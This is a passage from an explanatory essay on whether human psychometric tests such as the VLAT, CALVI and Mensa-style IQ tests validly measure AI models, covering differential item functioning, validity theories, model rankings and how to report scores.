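log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG,

where p is the chance of a right answer, R is the number of other items the test taker got right, and G is now the group: 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. A β₂ other than zero indicates uniform DIF, and a β₃ other than zero indicates non-uniform DIF. Zeinfeld and colleagues flagged an item only if the difference was statistically significant and the group terms noticeably improved the fit.

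They flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 mathematics items. Some differences were large even before adjusting for ability. On one question about diagrams of particles in a solution, 92 percent of students and 48 percent of chatbot runs were right. On a question about the conservation of matter, 48 percent of students and 98 percent of chatbot runs were right. Two chemistry experts reviewed the flagged items and concluded that chatbots were relatively good at applying formal rules and relatively bad at long calculations and at interpreting diagrams and subtle wording.

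To see how often the method gives false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of 60 people and repeated the analysis 50 times. It never flagged a mathematics question. On the chemistry test, it flagged three items in more than 10 percent of the repetitions, including one of the ten it had flagged with the chatbots. All three correlated very weakly with the rest of the test, so Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend leaving such items out. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged far more items with the chatbots, 17 in chemistry and 29 in mathematics, but it also gave more false alarms.

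This check doesn't address the sampling problem. Each random group had 60 different people, but the chatbot data came from only six models. If two of the six always miss an item, the analysis counts 40 wrong answers. A better check would pick six people at random and count each of them 20 times. Chance differences would be much larger, and the differences on some of the flagged items might no longer exceed them. The conclusion that different items are hard for chatbots and students is probably right, given the size of the gaps, but the number of items with DIF is uncertain.

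No published study appears to have formally tested the VLAT for measurement invariance between people and models. A reasonable test would give newly written items to a few hundred people and a few dozen models from as many developers as possible. Researchers would average each model's runs, count each model as one test taker, and repeat the analysis leaving out one developer at a time. They would also need models that score about as well as people do, so including the newest models would require much harder items than the VLAT's.

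The diagram questions stood out in the chemistry results because most of the other questions didn't depend on diagrams, but every VLAT item depends on a chart. If models were worse than people at seeing charts but better at reasoning about them, and every item required the same amount of each, a DIF analysis would detect neither difference.

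## Whether it is the same ability

A model could pass every test for differential item functioning (DIF) without having the ability that people use to read charts. Measurement invariance is a statistical property, and it doesn't establish what the latent trait θ is in either people or models.

Suppose a program contains the VLAT's answer key and a table of how likely people at each level of θ are to get each item right. If the program is set to θ = 0.5 and 70 percent of people at that level get an item right, it uses a random number to give the right answer 70 percent of the time. Its answers follow the human item response functions exactly, so a DIF analysis or a person-fit statistic would show nothing unusual at any setting. But the program never opens the images, and it would be useless on a new chart.

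Measurement invariance can also fail when the ability is the same. If the American place names in the original VLAT caused DIF for Korean test takers, it would be strange to conclude that Koreans have a different kind of chart-reading ability. Similarly, a model can read a chart correctly but lose the point because a scoring script rejects its wordy reply.

The 53 answers aren't enough to determine whether models and people are using the same ability. That also requires evidence about what else high scorers can do and how they produce their answers.

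### The charge of "ontological error"

In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues compare giving human tests to language models with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but if it displays 0, nobody concludes that the robot is dead. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A psychological test is a measuring instrument, not just a set of questions. Its developers choose the items and interpret the scores using a statistical model fitted to a particular population.
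2. Language models don't belong to that population, so the items may not relate to the trait in the same way.
3. The trait itself may not carry over, because psychologists derived it from the behavior of people, who have bodies and social lives.
4. Comparing scores between populations requires measurement invariance, so someone has to test for it first.
5. Treating a model's score as a measurement of the human trait without validating the test again is therefore an "ontological error", a mistake about what exists to be measured.

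The first premise is true of the VLAT, whose norms come from 191 online workers in the United States. The second is also true, but it is only a reason to check whether the test measures the same ability. The students Brockbank and colleagues tested weren't in the original population either, yet almost the same items were hard for them as for other American adults.

The third premise is much stronger for personality than for chart reading. Psychologists define personality by how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving, and it's unclear what that would mean for a model. Lee, Kim and Kwon defined visualization literacy as the skill of extracting information from charts, which doesn't presuppose a body or a social life. A model that reliably extracts information from new charts has at least some of that skill by definition. Whether the skill forms a single trait in models is a separate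 empirical question.

The heart monitor analogy also assumes what it is supposed to show. We know that a robot arm has no pulse because we know how engineers built it, but nobody has comparable knowledge about chart reading in models. Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that language models lack personality, and that researchers can only check whether the human theory of personality explains the models' answers. By their definition, the error would disappear if someone validated the test for models, so the fault is making a claim without enough evidence, which is serious but not ontological.

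Their best argument uses the psychologist Paul Meehl's idea that a good test puts a theory in "grave danger" of failing. Showing that a model's average personality scores are close to people's doesn't put the theory in such danger. On a questionnaire that balances opposite statements, a model that gives the same reply to every item can score near the middle of the scale, where most people are.

A VLAT with new items is a much riskier test. A model that couldn't read charts and guessed would get about 17.5 of the 53 items right, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. GPT-5.2 got about 48 right on Seto and colleagues' version, over nine standard deviations higher, so it wasn't only guessing. But this result doesn't test whether GPT-5.2 has the *same* ability as people, because a model with a quite different ability could also get 48 right.

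### Performance without a shared trait

One can avoid the problem by treating a score as a record of what the test taker did. GPT-4's percentile then means only that it scored lower than most of the norm group under certain conditions. It no longer implies that GPT-4 reads charts worse than most people, so the test doesn't have to measure the same trait in both.

This is a reasonable way to talk. A car that covers 100 meters in six seconds is faster than every human sprinter, and the comparison makes sense even though cars and people move in different ways. It is also useful to anyone who wants to travel quickly.

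People usually want to conclude more from a percentile than how well someone did on the test itself. Someone at the 99th percentile of people in the 100 meters can probably also jump far and run up a flight of stairs, but a car with the same time can't do either. Similarly, a person's VLAT score is interesting because it suggests how they will do with other charts, not because it shows whether they can look up Japan's internet speed.

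Sühr and colleagues discuss a version of this view from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who argues that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning by letting researchers compare methods on the same tasks. They accept that benchmarks are useful for this, but they don't accept that a comparison between models and people will hold on other tasks. One of their reasons is that models' accuracy changed considerably when researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image recognition benchmarks. If a model's accuracy drops on a rebuilt test and people's doesn't, the model's percentile drops too.

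The performance view therefore holds as long as one makes no predictions from it. "GPT-4 got fewer VLAT items right than most people did" is true however GPT-4 arrived at its answers, but we would need further evidence to claim that it will misread more of the charts in this report than most people would.

### Two accounts of validity

Test theorists disagree about what makes a test valid, and the disagreement matters here. In 2004, Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a realist definition, which Sühr and colleagues adopt. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if

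- the attribute exists, and
- variations in the attribute cause variations in the test's results.

The program with the answer key doesn't have the attribute, so the attribute can't cause its result. A model that has memorized some items may have the attribute, but the attribute doesn't cause its results on those items.

Establishing that an attribute exists can take a long time. Sühr and colleagues give the example of working memory, which psychologists proposed as separate from short-term memory in 1974, and cite evidence for the distinction from as late as 1999.

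Causes should be easier to study in models than in people, because a researcher can change a model's training data, parameters or instructions and start again from the same point. Changing the chart is a simple experiment of this kind. When Soohyun Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro charts that contradicted the facts, it chose the chart's answer 91 percent of the time. The charts must therefore have caused most of its answers, which is good evidence that the model was reading them. But on the realist account, a human percentile also requires that the attribute that makes some models score higher than others is the same one that makes some people score higher than others. If it isn't, the percentile doesn't place the model on the human scale of ability, even if all the statistics match.

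The educational measurement researcher Michael Kane takes a different approach. For Kane, validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of the scores, not to the test itself. Whoever uses a score has to spell out the inferences that lead from it to a conclusion and defend each one. Suppose a company wants to use a model's VLAT percentile to decide whether the model can replace a person who reads charts for its reports. It needs at least four inferences:

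| Inference | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| From replies to a score | The scoring counts right answers as right, for the model and for people |
| From 53 items to similar items | The model would do about as well on new items of the same kind |
| From the test to the company's charts | Test takers who do better on the VLAT also do better on these charts, whether they are people or models |
| From ability to a decision | The model's mistakes would cost the company no more than a person's |

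None of these requires that the model and people share an inner trait. The third is the hardest to defend because it depends on evidence that VLAT scores correlate with other skills, and all of that evidence comes from people.

Sühr and colleagues argue that results like GPT-4's widely publicized bar exam score encourage misplaced trust. They point to three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. People who pass the bar exam rarely invent cases, so clients can normally assume their lawyer won't, even though the exam doesn't test for it.

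On both accounts, it matters what else a high score predicts. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called the web of such predictions a *nomological network* in 1955. Sühr and colleagues warn that a correlation between two AI benchmarks is weak evidence that both measure a humanlike trait, since model size and training alone could produce the correlation. They ask for correlations with things that indicate the trait in people.

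### People and models on misleading charts

The CALVI test (Critical Thinking Assessment for Literacy in Visualizations) compares how well people read normal and misleading charts. Its 45 trick items use charts that can lead readers to a wrong conclusion, for example because an axis is upside down. In the tryout, 497 people each answered 15 of these items, chosen at random, and 15 normal items with well-made charts. They got right 39 percent of the trick items and 80 percent of the normal ones. People's abilities on the two kinds of item correlated at 0.63, so people who read normal charts well tend to be harder to mislead, but there are many exceptions.

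Pandey and Ottley gave the VLAT and CALVI's trick items to four models from 2024, ten times each. These are the percentages of correct answers, with percentiles calculated from normal curves. The VLAT percentiles use corrected scores and the original norms.

| Test taker | VLAT | Percentile | CALVI trick items | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 65.5 | 50th | 39.0 | 50th |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9 | 51st | 21.8 | 14th |
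| GPT-4o | 49.8 | 5th | 28.2 | 25th |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 43.8 | 1st | 24.4 | 18th |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.5 | 1st | 30.0 | 29th |

The best and worst models on the VLAT swapped places on CALVI. This is only weak evidence that the VLAT percentile predicts nothing about models, because Gemini and Claude differ by fewer than four of the 45 questions on CALVI, and with four models, the best and worst would swap places by chance one time in 12.

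The sharp drop from the VLAT to CALVI doesn't distinguish models from people either, since people also do much worse on trick items. Claude's results would be only somewhat unusual for a person. Given the correlation of 0.63 and the measurement error in both tests, roughly one in ten people with an average VLAT score would do as badly on CALVI as Claude did.

The CALVI percentiles are also rough. Each person answered only 15 trick items, which spreads out their scores. If they had answered all 45, as the models did, the standard deviation would probably have been about 12 percentage points instead of 16, and Claude would be at about the 8th percentile.

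The results for each type of trick are more informative:

- *Totals instead of rates.* A map of crimes in each state may mainly show where most people live. Only about 10 percent of people avoided this kind of mistake, but Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini avoided it every time.
- *Missing data.* All four models failed every time. People found this type very hard too, so it isn't evidence of a difference.
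- *Axes that run in an unusual direction.* About half of people answered correctly, compared with 8 to 18 percent for the models.
- *Labels in a scrambled order.* This was one of the easiest types for people, but the models got only 12 to 18 percent right.

The first, third and fourth types suggest that people and models have different weaknesses. But the 45 items are spread over 11 types, so each result depends on only a few questions.

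Caution might explain some of the models' results. Gemini skipped 22.5 percent of the VLAT's items, compared with 7 to 8 percent for the others, and this lowered its score. On CALVI, the right answer is often that the chart doesn't give enough information, so the same caution may have helped. A cautious person would be affected in the same way, which is a reason to compare habits as well as scores before concluding that the abilities differ.

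### Naming what is wrong with a chart

Seto and colleagues ran a related experiment with newer models. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had all beaten the human average on their version of the VLAT. The researchers then gave each model 2,855 misleading charts, each with one intended flaw, and 285 charts from which they had removed the flaw. In the prompt, they defined the possible flaws and asked the model to list all that applied, or to return an empty list if none did.

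They scored each list with the Jaccard index, which is the number of flaws in both the model's list and the answer key, divided by the number in either. A model that named the right flaw and two wrong ones got 1/3. The researchers grouped the misleading charts into 57 combinations of flaw and chart type and took the median score for each. Claude had a median of 1 on 21 combinations and 0 on 20. GPT-5.2 had a median of 1 on six and Gemini on two. The models also named flaws in the corrected charts. Gemini named 625 in 285 charts, GPT-5.2 named 418 and Claude 250.

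Seto and colleagues expected GPT-5.2 and Gemini to do better than Claude because they had scored higher on the VLAT. Claude did better instead, but this result is weak evidence that the two skills are unrelated in models. The scoring script made Claude's VLAT score too low. The answer key for spotting flaws also lists only the intended flaw, so a model that noticed a second real problem would lose points. The most common false alarm was that a chart was too small, which is partly a matter of opinion.

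A more basic problem is that nobody has given the task to people. The closest human evidence suggests they would find it hard too. In CALVI's tryout, 124 people saw a pie chart whose slices didn't match the percentages printed on them. Only 16 answered that the chart didn't provide adequate information, and few of the others mentioned the mismatch when they explained their answers. If people with high VLAT scores are also bad at naming flaws, the models' poor results don't distinguish them from people.

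Seto and colleagues suggest collecting human results as future work. If a few hundred people looked for the flaws in a sample of the same charts, using the same definitions, their results would show whether the models do worse than people with similar VLAT scores. That comparison matters more than the models' absolute scores.

### How models arrive at their answers

Another way to compare abilities is to look at the process. In *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, Dong and Crisan (2025) studied four small open models as they answered questions from the Mini-VLAT. For each patch of the chart, they multiplied how much a given word draws on that patch inside the model (the *attention*) by how strongly the answer depends on that connection (the *gradient*). They then laid the results over the chart as a heat map.

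When asked for the average internet speed in Japan, all four models connected the word "Japan" with the label on the axis. But only ChartGemma, a model trained specifically on questions about charts, clearly focused on Japan's bar, and it alone gave the right answer. LLaVA seems to have answered from prior knowledge without using the bars. Without answer options, ChartGemma got about 58 percent of the Mini-VLAT's questions right and LLaVA about 20 percent.

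This is a clear case of the realist's worry. If LLaVA had happened to produce the right speed from memory, it would have earned the same point as ChartGemma without reading the chart.

Even ChartGemma sometimes focused on the right place and still gave a wrong answer. When asked which city's metro had the most stations, it focused on Shanghai, the correct city, but answered Beijing. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) suggests how this can happen. Some models in that study reported the wrong coordinates for data points and then based wrong answers on them. They did much better when the researchers supplied the correct coordinates. The researchers could even recover the correct coordinates from the part of the model that processes the image, so the models had apparently lost the information on its way to the part that produces language.

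A person with this problem would see a bar's exact height but report a different one. That may happen occasionally, but it's unlikely to be the main reason some people score lower than others on the VLAT. Differences in schooling and practice seem more important. If the transfer from vision to language separates strong models from weak ones, a realist would have to say that the VLAT measures different attributes in people and models.

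On Kane's account, the process matters only if it changes what one can predict, and it might well. A person who reads a simple bar chart correctly will rarely misstate the height of a bar in a similar chart, but a model with a faulty transfer might do so unpredictably.

The evidence on process is limited. Dong and Crisan examined models much smaller than the leading ones, whose internal workings outside researchers can't inspect. They describe reading the heat maps as "more of an art than a science". A heat map shows which parts of a chart influenced an answer, but not what the model did with them. How people read charts is also poorly understood. Michael Correll, a visualization researcher, says in an interview for Ge and colleagues' study, "I just don't know how people read bar charts". People might follow the top of a bar across to the axis or quickly compare areas.

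### Disagreement about the ability in people

Asking whether models have the *same* ability as people assumes that people have a single ability. Ge and colleagues, 15 researchers in the field, interviewed 14 members of their group about what visualization literacy is, and they didn't agree. Nine of the 15 have helped design tests of it.

Kwon, one of the VLAT's three developers, now describes visualization literacy as several skills at different levels, connected to mathematics, language and a sense of shapes. Kwon also considers it "highly contextual", so someone may solve a problem with a chart in one setting but not in another. Matthew Kay compares the charts used in business and in academic research to dialects. Correll doubts that visualization literacy is a meaningful concept.

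They also disagree with some of the tasks in the tests. Thirteen of the VLAT's 53 items require looking up a value, but Yuan Cui, who led the work on the adaptive VLAT, says that for this, "I go to a table". Kay would like tests to focus more on what people actually use charts for.

If Correll is right, the realist's first condition fails for people as well, and there is no human trait for a model to have or lack. Brockbank and colleagues found that four factors predict people's errors much better than the VLAT's categories do. This also makes a single trait less plausible, although several related skills could still share a common cause.

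A person's percentile could still be useful because it predicts other things about people, such as how quickly they learn an unfamiliar type of chart. Researchers can test directly whether it does the same for models. Pandey and Ottley found a correlation of 0.62 between the Mini-VLAT and a test of parallel coordinates plots, which implies that a person at the 90th percentile on the Mini-VLAT would on average be at about the 79th on the other test. A researcher could give their tutorial and test to a few dozen models and to a larger group of people than the original 27. If models at the 90th percentile on the Mini-VLAT typically ended up near the 20th on the parallel coordinates test, their Mini-VLAT percentile would be a poor predictor of what they can learn, even if it described their Mini-VLAT performance perfectly.

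## Ranking models against each other and reporting scores

People use percentiles to compare a model with humans, as in the claim that GPT-4 reads charts better than about 16 percent of people, and to rank models against each other. If one model is at the 64th percentile and another at the 86th, the second looks like the better choice for reading charts. Comparing a model with humans requires a test that works the same way for both, but ranking models only requires a test that works the same way for all the models being ranked.

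Suppose every VLAT item is harder for models than for people by 1 on the θ scale. A model at θ = 1 then scores like a person at 0, and a model at θ = 2 scores like a person at 1. Both models' human percentiles are too low, but the models are still ranked in the right order.

Conversely, a test might work well for people and most models, while one company's models lose points because they explain their answers when the scoring script expects a single letter. Something like this probably lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score in Seto and colleagues' study, so its last place among the three models is doubtful, even apart from any comparison with people. Contamination also distorts the ranking most when it affects only some models.

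A ranking also needs enough questions. When two models answer the same 53 items, only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose the first model gets 10 items right that the second misses, and the second gets 4 right that the first misses. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time. Yet a model that gained six items would rise from the 50th to the 77th percentile of Brockbank and colleagues' participants.

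### What the conversion to percentiles does

On one test with one norm group, a higher score never gets a lower percentile, so converting scores to percentiles can't reverse the order of two models. The conversion adds information about how the norm group scored, but none about the models.

Converting scores to percentiles changes how large the differences between models look. The four invented models below answer every VLAT item and get only four-option items wrong. Their percentiles are based on a normal curve with the original norms.

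| Wrong answers | Corrected score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 29.00 | 51st |
| 15 | 33.00 | 70th |
| 4 | 47.67 | 99.0th |
| 1 | 51.67 | 99.7th |

Making three fewer mistakes raises a model's score by 19 percentile points in the middle of the scale and by less than one near the top. The difference at the top is probably more important to someone who has to check a model's work, because the last model makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the one listed before it.

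Averaging percentiles from several tests can rank models differently than averaging their scores. Suppose two tests both have the VLAT's norms. One model scores 53 and 25, and another scores 40 and 36. The first model has the higher average score, 39 against 38, but the lower average percentile, 66 against 86.

### Equal totals, different uses

Two models can also have the same total and be good at different things. Here are two more invented models:

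| Task | Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a value | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| Find an extreme | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Find a trend or correlation | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Other tasks | 23 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 53 | 40 | 40 |

Both would be at about the 52nd percentile of Brockbank and colleagues' participants. But a company copying figures from charts into a database should choose Model A, and a newspaper checking captions about trends should choose Model B.

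If the test had 5 items on values and 13 on trends, and the models kept the same accuracy on each task, Model A would get about 34 right and Model B about 44. Their order depends on the mix of questions, so neither is simply better at reading charts.

Real models show a milder version of this. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Claude leads 167 to 164.

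### The Tracking AI leaderboard

The most popular human scale for ranking models is IQ. The American journalist Maxim Lott gives IQ tests to more than 30 models and publishes the results on his website, Tracking AI. He uses a public test by Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs, and a second set of questions that he keeps unpublished so that models can't have trained on it.

An IQ score expresses a percentile on a different scale. The scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so an IQ of 136 is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, or at the 99.2nd percentile of a normal curve. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the unpublished set. The Taiwanese news site ETtoday reported in its headline, *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), that this was higher than 99 percent of humans.

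Other articles got the arithmetic wrong. *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), said that only about 1 percent of people reach 130, but on the normal curve it is 2.3 percent. When OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test in 2025, the headline of CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* put it above 98 percent of people.

CryptoSlate also complained that the site didn't explain how it converts scores to IQs. For the public test, the published results fit a simple rule:

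IQ = 46 + 3 × number of right answers.

The Chinese portal 网易 (NetEase), in *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), gives an IQ of 64 for 6 right answers out of 35, 148 for 34 and 151 for all 35. Best of AI's *AIs ranked by IQ; AI passes 100 IQ for first time* (2024) gives an early GPT-4 result of 13 right answers and an IQ of 85. All four scores fit a rule in which IQ is 46 plus three points per right answer. Under this rule, the average person gets 18 puzzles right, with a standard deviation of 5. Each puzzle has six options, so blind guessing would earn an IQ of about 64.

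In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both had the maximum of 151, according to NetEase. These are the latest figures, but both companies have since released newer models.

The claim that GPT-5.6 beat 99 percent of people can't be traced to any identifiable group of people who took the same test. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* gives 100 as the population average but doesn't describe the people that average is based on. No human results on the unpublished questions appear to be public. Mensa Norway also calls the result an "indication" of general cognitive abilities and no substitute for a professional test, and Mensa International offers a version "for entertainment purposes only".

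The leaderboard's scale goes higher than Mensa Norway's, which reports only scores from 85 to 145 for people. A person who solved all 35 puzzles would get 145, while a model with the same answers gets 151. On the normal curve, about one person in 740 is above 145 and one in 3,000 is above 151, but the two scores are only two puzzles apart on the leaderboard's scale. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) extrapolated the leaderboard's scores to an IQ of 170 on the public test by September 2026. No model could have reached that, because the maximum score is 151. The projection for the unpublished set, 140 in June 2026, was much closer.

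The unpublished set is a sensible precaution against memorization. In 2025, o3 scored 136 (99th percentile) on the public test but 116 (86th percentile) on the unpublished one. Jaš suggests contamination as a reason older models do relatively well on the public test. But the unpublished questions may be harder than their conversion to IQ assumes. Only results from people could show which explanation is right.

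Test conditions differ as well. People see the puzzles as pictures and have 25 minutes, while some of the models get descriptions in words. Writing a description means picking out the shapes and their positions, which is part of solving the puzzle. The descriptions can't explain all the high scores, because GPT-6 Astra got its 151 from the images, and the image version of GPT-5.6 also scored 136. Lott averages each model's seven most recent runs, but the site gave no standard deviations or confidence intervals when CryptoSlate described it.

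The pattern of errors gives more support for comparing models with people. Mensa Norway ordered the puzzles from easiest to hardest, and models mostly find the later ones harder too. NetEase reports that nearly all models solve the first ten, only five solve the last one, and only two solve number 33. This suggests that similar things make the puzzles hard for people and models, but the evidence is weak without people's results on each puzzle.

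A high IQ also predicts different things about people and models. ChatGPT scored a verbal IQ of 155 when a Finnish psychologist gave it the verbal part of a standard adult intelligence test in March 2023, according to NetEase. A year later, the best model had only just passed the human average on Mensa Norway's visual puzzles, where a person with a verbal IQ of 155 would usually do much better. Today's models are good at both, but they may not have the other abilities that go with a high IQ in people. ETtoday notes that the score doesn't cover factual accuracy, the use of tools or planning over long tasks.

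Most of these problems matter less for comparing models with each other. GPT-5.6's lead over Claude 5 Fable, which scored 130 on the unpublished set, doesn't depend on human norms, though both models must have taken the questions in the same form. A margin of error would make the lead more convincing. Ranking the models by the number of right answers would give the same order without comparing them to people.

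A newer site assigns IQs to models without an IQ test. According to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*, it converts results on 12 AI benchmarks into IQs for four kinds of reasoning and averages them. The benchmarks include research-level mathematics, on which most people would score close to zero. Such a test can't tell average people apart, so it can't establish which score corresponds to an IQ of 100. Because the site averages the converted scores, the choice of conversion can also affect which model ranks higher.

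### Alternatives to a percentile

There are at least six other ways to report a model's result, and each has its own costs.

| What to report | Main cost | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, with the test conditions | A page of documentation | Whether the score is high or low for a person |
| Results by question type | Many more questions | Which model is better overall |
| Whether the model meets a fixed standard | Choosing and defending the standard | How many people would meet it |
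| Rank in a new human sample tested under the model's conditions | A few hundred participants | Whether the test measures the same ability in both |
| Trait level from an item response model fitted to AI models | Results from dozens of unrelated models | Anything about people |
| Score on a test designed for AI models | Building and validating a new test | How people compare, unless they take it too |

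A raw score should be the starting point, since all the other results except those from a new test can be calculated from the same answers with some additional data. Documenting the test conditions takes little effort. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the company's testing parameters, prompt templates and rules for extracting answers from replies.

Results by question type would show the difference between Models A and B, but the VLAT has too few items of most types for those results to be precise. A model that gets four of the five trend items right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent.

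A fixed standard suits people who want to know whether a model is reliable enough for a particular job. *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, sets such a standard when it requires a model to answer every version of a question correctly on every attempt. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) reported that none of the 18 models met this standard throughout the test. People might not meet it either.

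Testing a model against a strict standard also requires a long test. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misreads fewer than 1 percent of similar charts, a model would have to answer about 300 questions without a mistake. A perfect score on the VLAT's 53 items only rules out an error rate above about 5.5 percent.

A new human sample is the best choice for anyone who wants to rank a model against humans. At 12 dollars an hour, 400 people taking a half-hour test would cost 2,400 dollars in wages. Sampling error alone would give a percentile near the middle of the scale a margin of error of about 5 points. The new sample would establish who the test-takers are, what conditions they had and how hard the new questions are for them, but measurement invariance would still have to be tested separately.

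Item response models are more useful for ordering AI models. If the old and new tests share anchor items, researchers can replace questions that have become too easy and still compare new models with old ones. But the usual version assumes that models of equal ability have the same chance of answering a given question correctly, which is the invariance that a ranking needs.

Some people would object to giving up human comparisons. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* argues that data on people's performance are "our only tool to calibrate the interpretation of scores", and that any test that measures intelligence accurately, directly, completely and exclusively in people will also work for models. The claim about tests is nearly true by definition, but no existing test is known to meet those conditions, and a test that only people have taken can appear to meet them when it doesn't. The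 essay is more persuasive about the need for human data, because without people's results it's hard to know whether a model's score of 70 percent reflects a weak model or a difficult test.

### New tests from 2026

Test developers have started to collect better human data. *SVLAT* (Do, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for scientific images, such as pictures made from medical scans or airflow simulations. It has 49 items about 18 images, and 485 people took it in the main trial, compared with 191 for the VLAT. People must be able to answer each item from the image and its caption, without scientific knowledge. This makes the test fairer to people, but a model could still answer from what it already knows.

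The reliability is 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the VLAT. For a person in the middle of the distribution, one standard error either way spans the 34th to the 66th percentile, only slightly narrower than the VLAT's 31st to 69th. A larger norm group makes the distribution more precise, but not an individual person's score. The materials are also public, so future models may train on them.

Do and colleagues argue that human baselines and comparisons of models were poorly defined in this area because there was no standard test. With the human baseline from their trial, a researcher can now give the test to a model and report its rank among 485 people, but would still have to show that the items work the same way for models as for people.

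In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) are more careful than most about what their scores mean. They gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, morality and related attitudes, five times each in Chinese and in English. They describe the results as profiles of how models respond, not as evidence of humanlike personality. They call the patterns "context dependent", based on their comparison with human reference data and their tests of other prompts.

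They also recorded which questions the models didn't answer. After several retries, 13 percent of the questions still had no valid answer, and the rate ranged from 2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models often failed to answer questions about extraversion but rarely failed to answer those about dominance or harm, so leaving out the unanswered questions would have hidden a real difference between models. Reports on chart tests should list unanswered questions separately for the same reason.

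The models answered so consistently that the researchers could identify a model from its answers. But switching languages raised some of a model's scores and lowered others, by amounts that differed between models. Two models could therefore swap ranks on a trait when the language changes, even if both are perfectly consistent within each language.

Questions written specifically for AI models don't guarantee a stable ranking either. Contreras asked 25 models about the same tendencies using direct statements and short scenarios. The two formats produced unrelated rankings, with an average correlation of −0.07. Chart questions have right answers, so they should rank models more consistently, but a researcher can check by asking for the same information in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

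### Reporting the same result in two ways

A weak report of Bendeck and Stasko's result would be:

> GPT-4's visualization literacy is around the 16th percentile of humans.

A sound one is longer:

> In early 2024, GPT-4 got 28 of the VLAT's 53 published questions right in all three attempts, omitted nine and missed 16. It got four of five questions right on trends but only three of 13 on reading values. Its corrected score of 19.67 would be at about the 13th percentile (plausibly the 2nd to the 44th) of 191 American online workers, who had one attempt and 25 seconds per question. But nobody has tested whether the VLAT measures the same ability in GPT-4 as in people.

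A reader who only wants to choose between models can do without everything after the semicolon, and needs the other models' results on the same questions instead. These are the reasons for the changes:

- *The number of right answers replaces "visualization literacy".* Bendeck and Stasko observed the answers, while the ability is an inference from them.
- *The date and the word "published" are new.* Models change quickly, and GPT-4 could have seen the questions during training.
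- *The omissions and the results by task are new.* Another model could get the same score by guessing more, or by reading values well and trends badly.
- *The 13th percentile replaces the 16th, with a range.* The 13th is what the norms give for a score of 19.67, and the range shows how little one sitting of a 53-item test can establish.
- *"191 American online workers" replaces "humans".* Other groups of people would put the same score anywhere from the 7th to the 39th percentile.
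- *The attempts and the time limit are new.* GPT-4 and the norm group took the test under different conditions.
- *The last clause is new.* Without it, a reader would naturally assume that GPT-4 reads other charts about as well as a person at the 13th percentile does.
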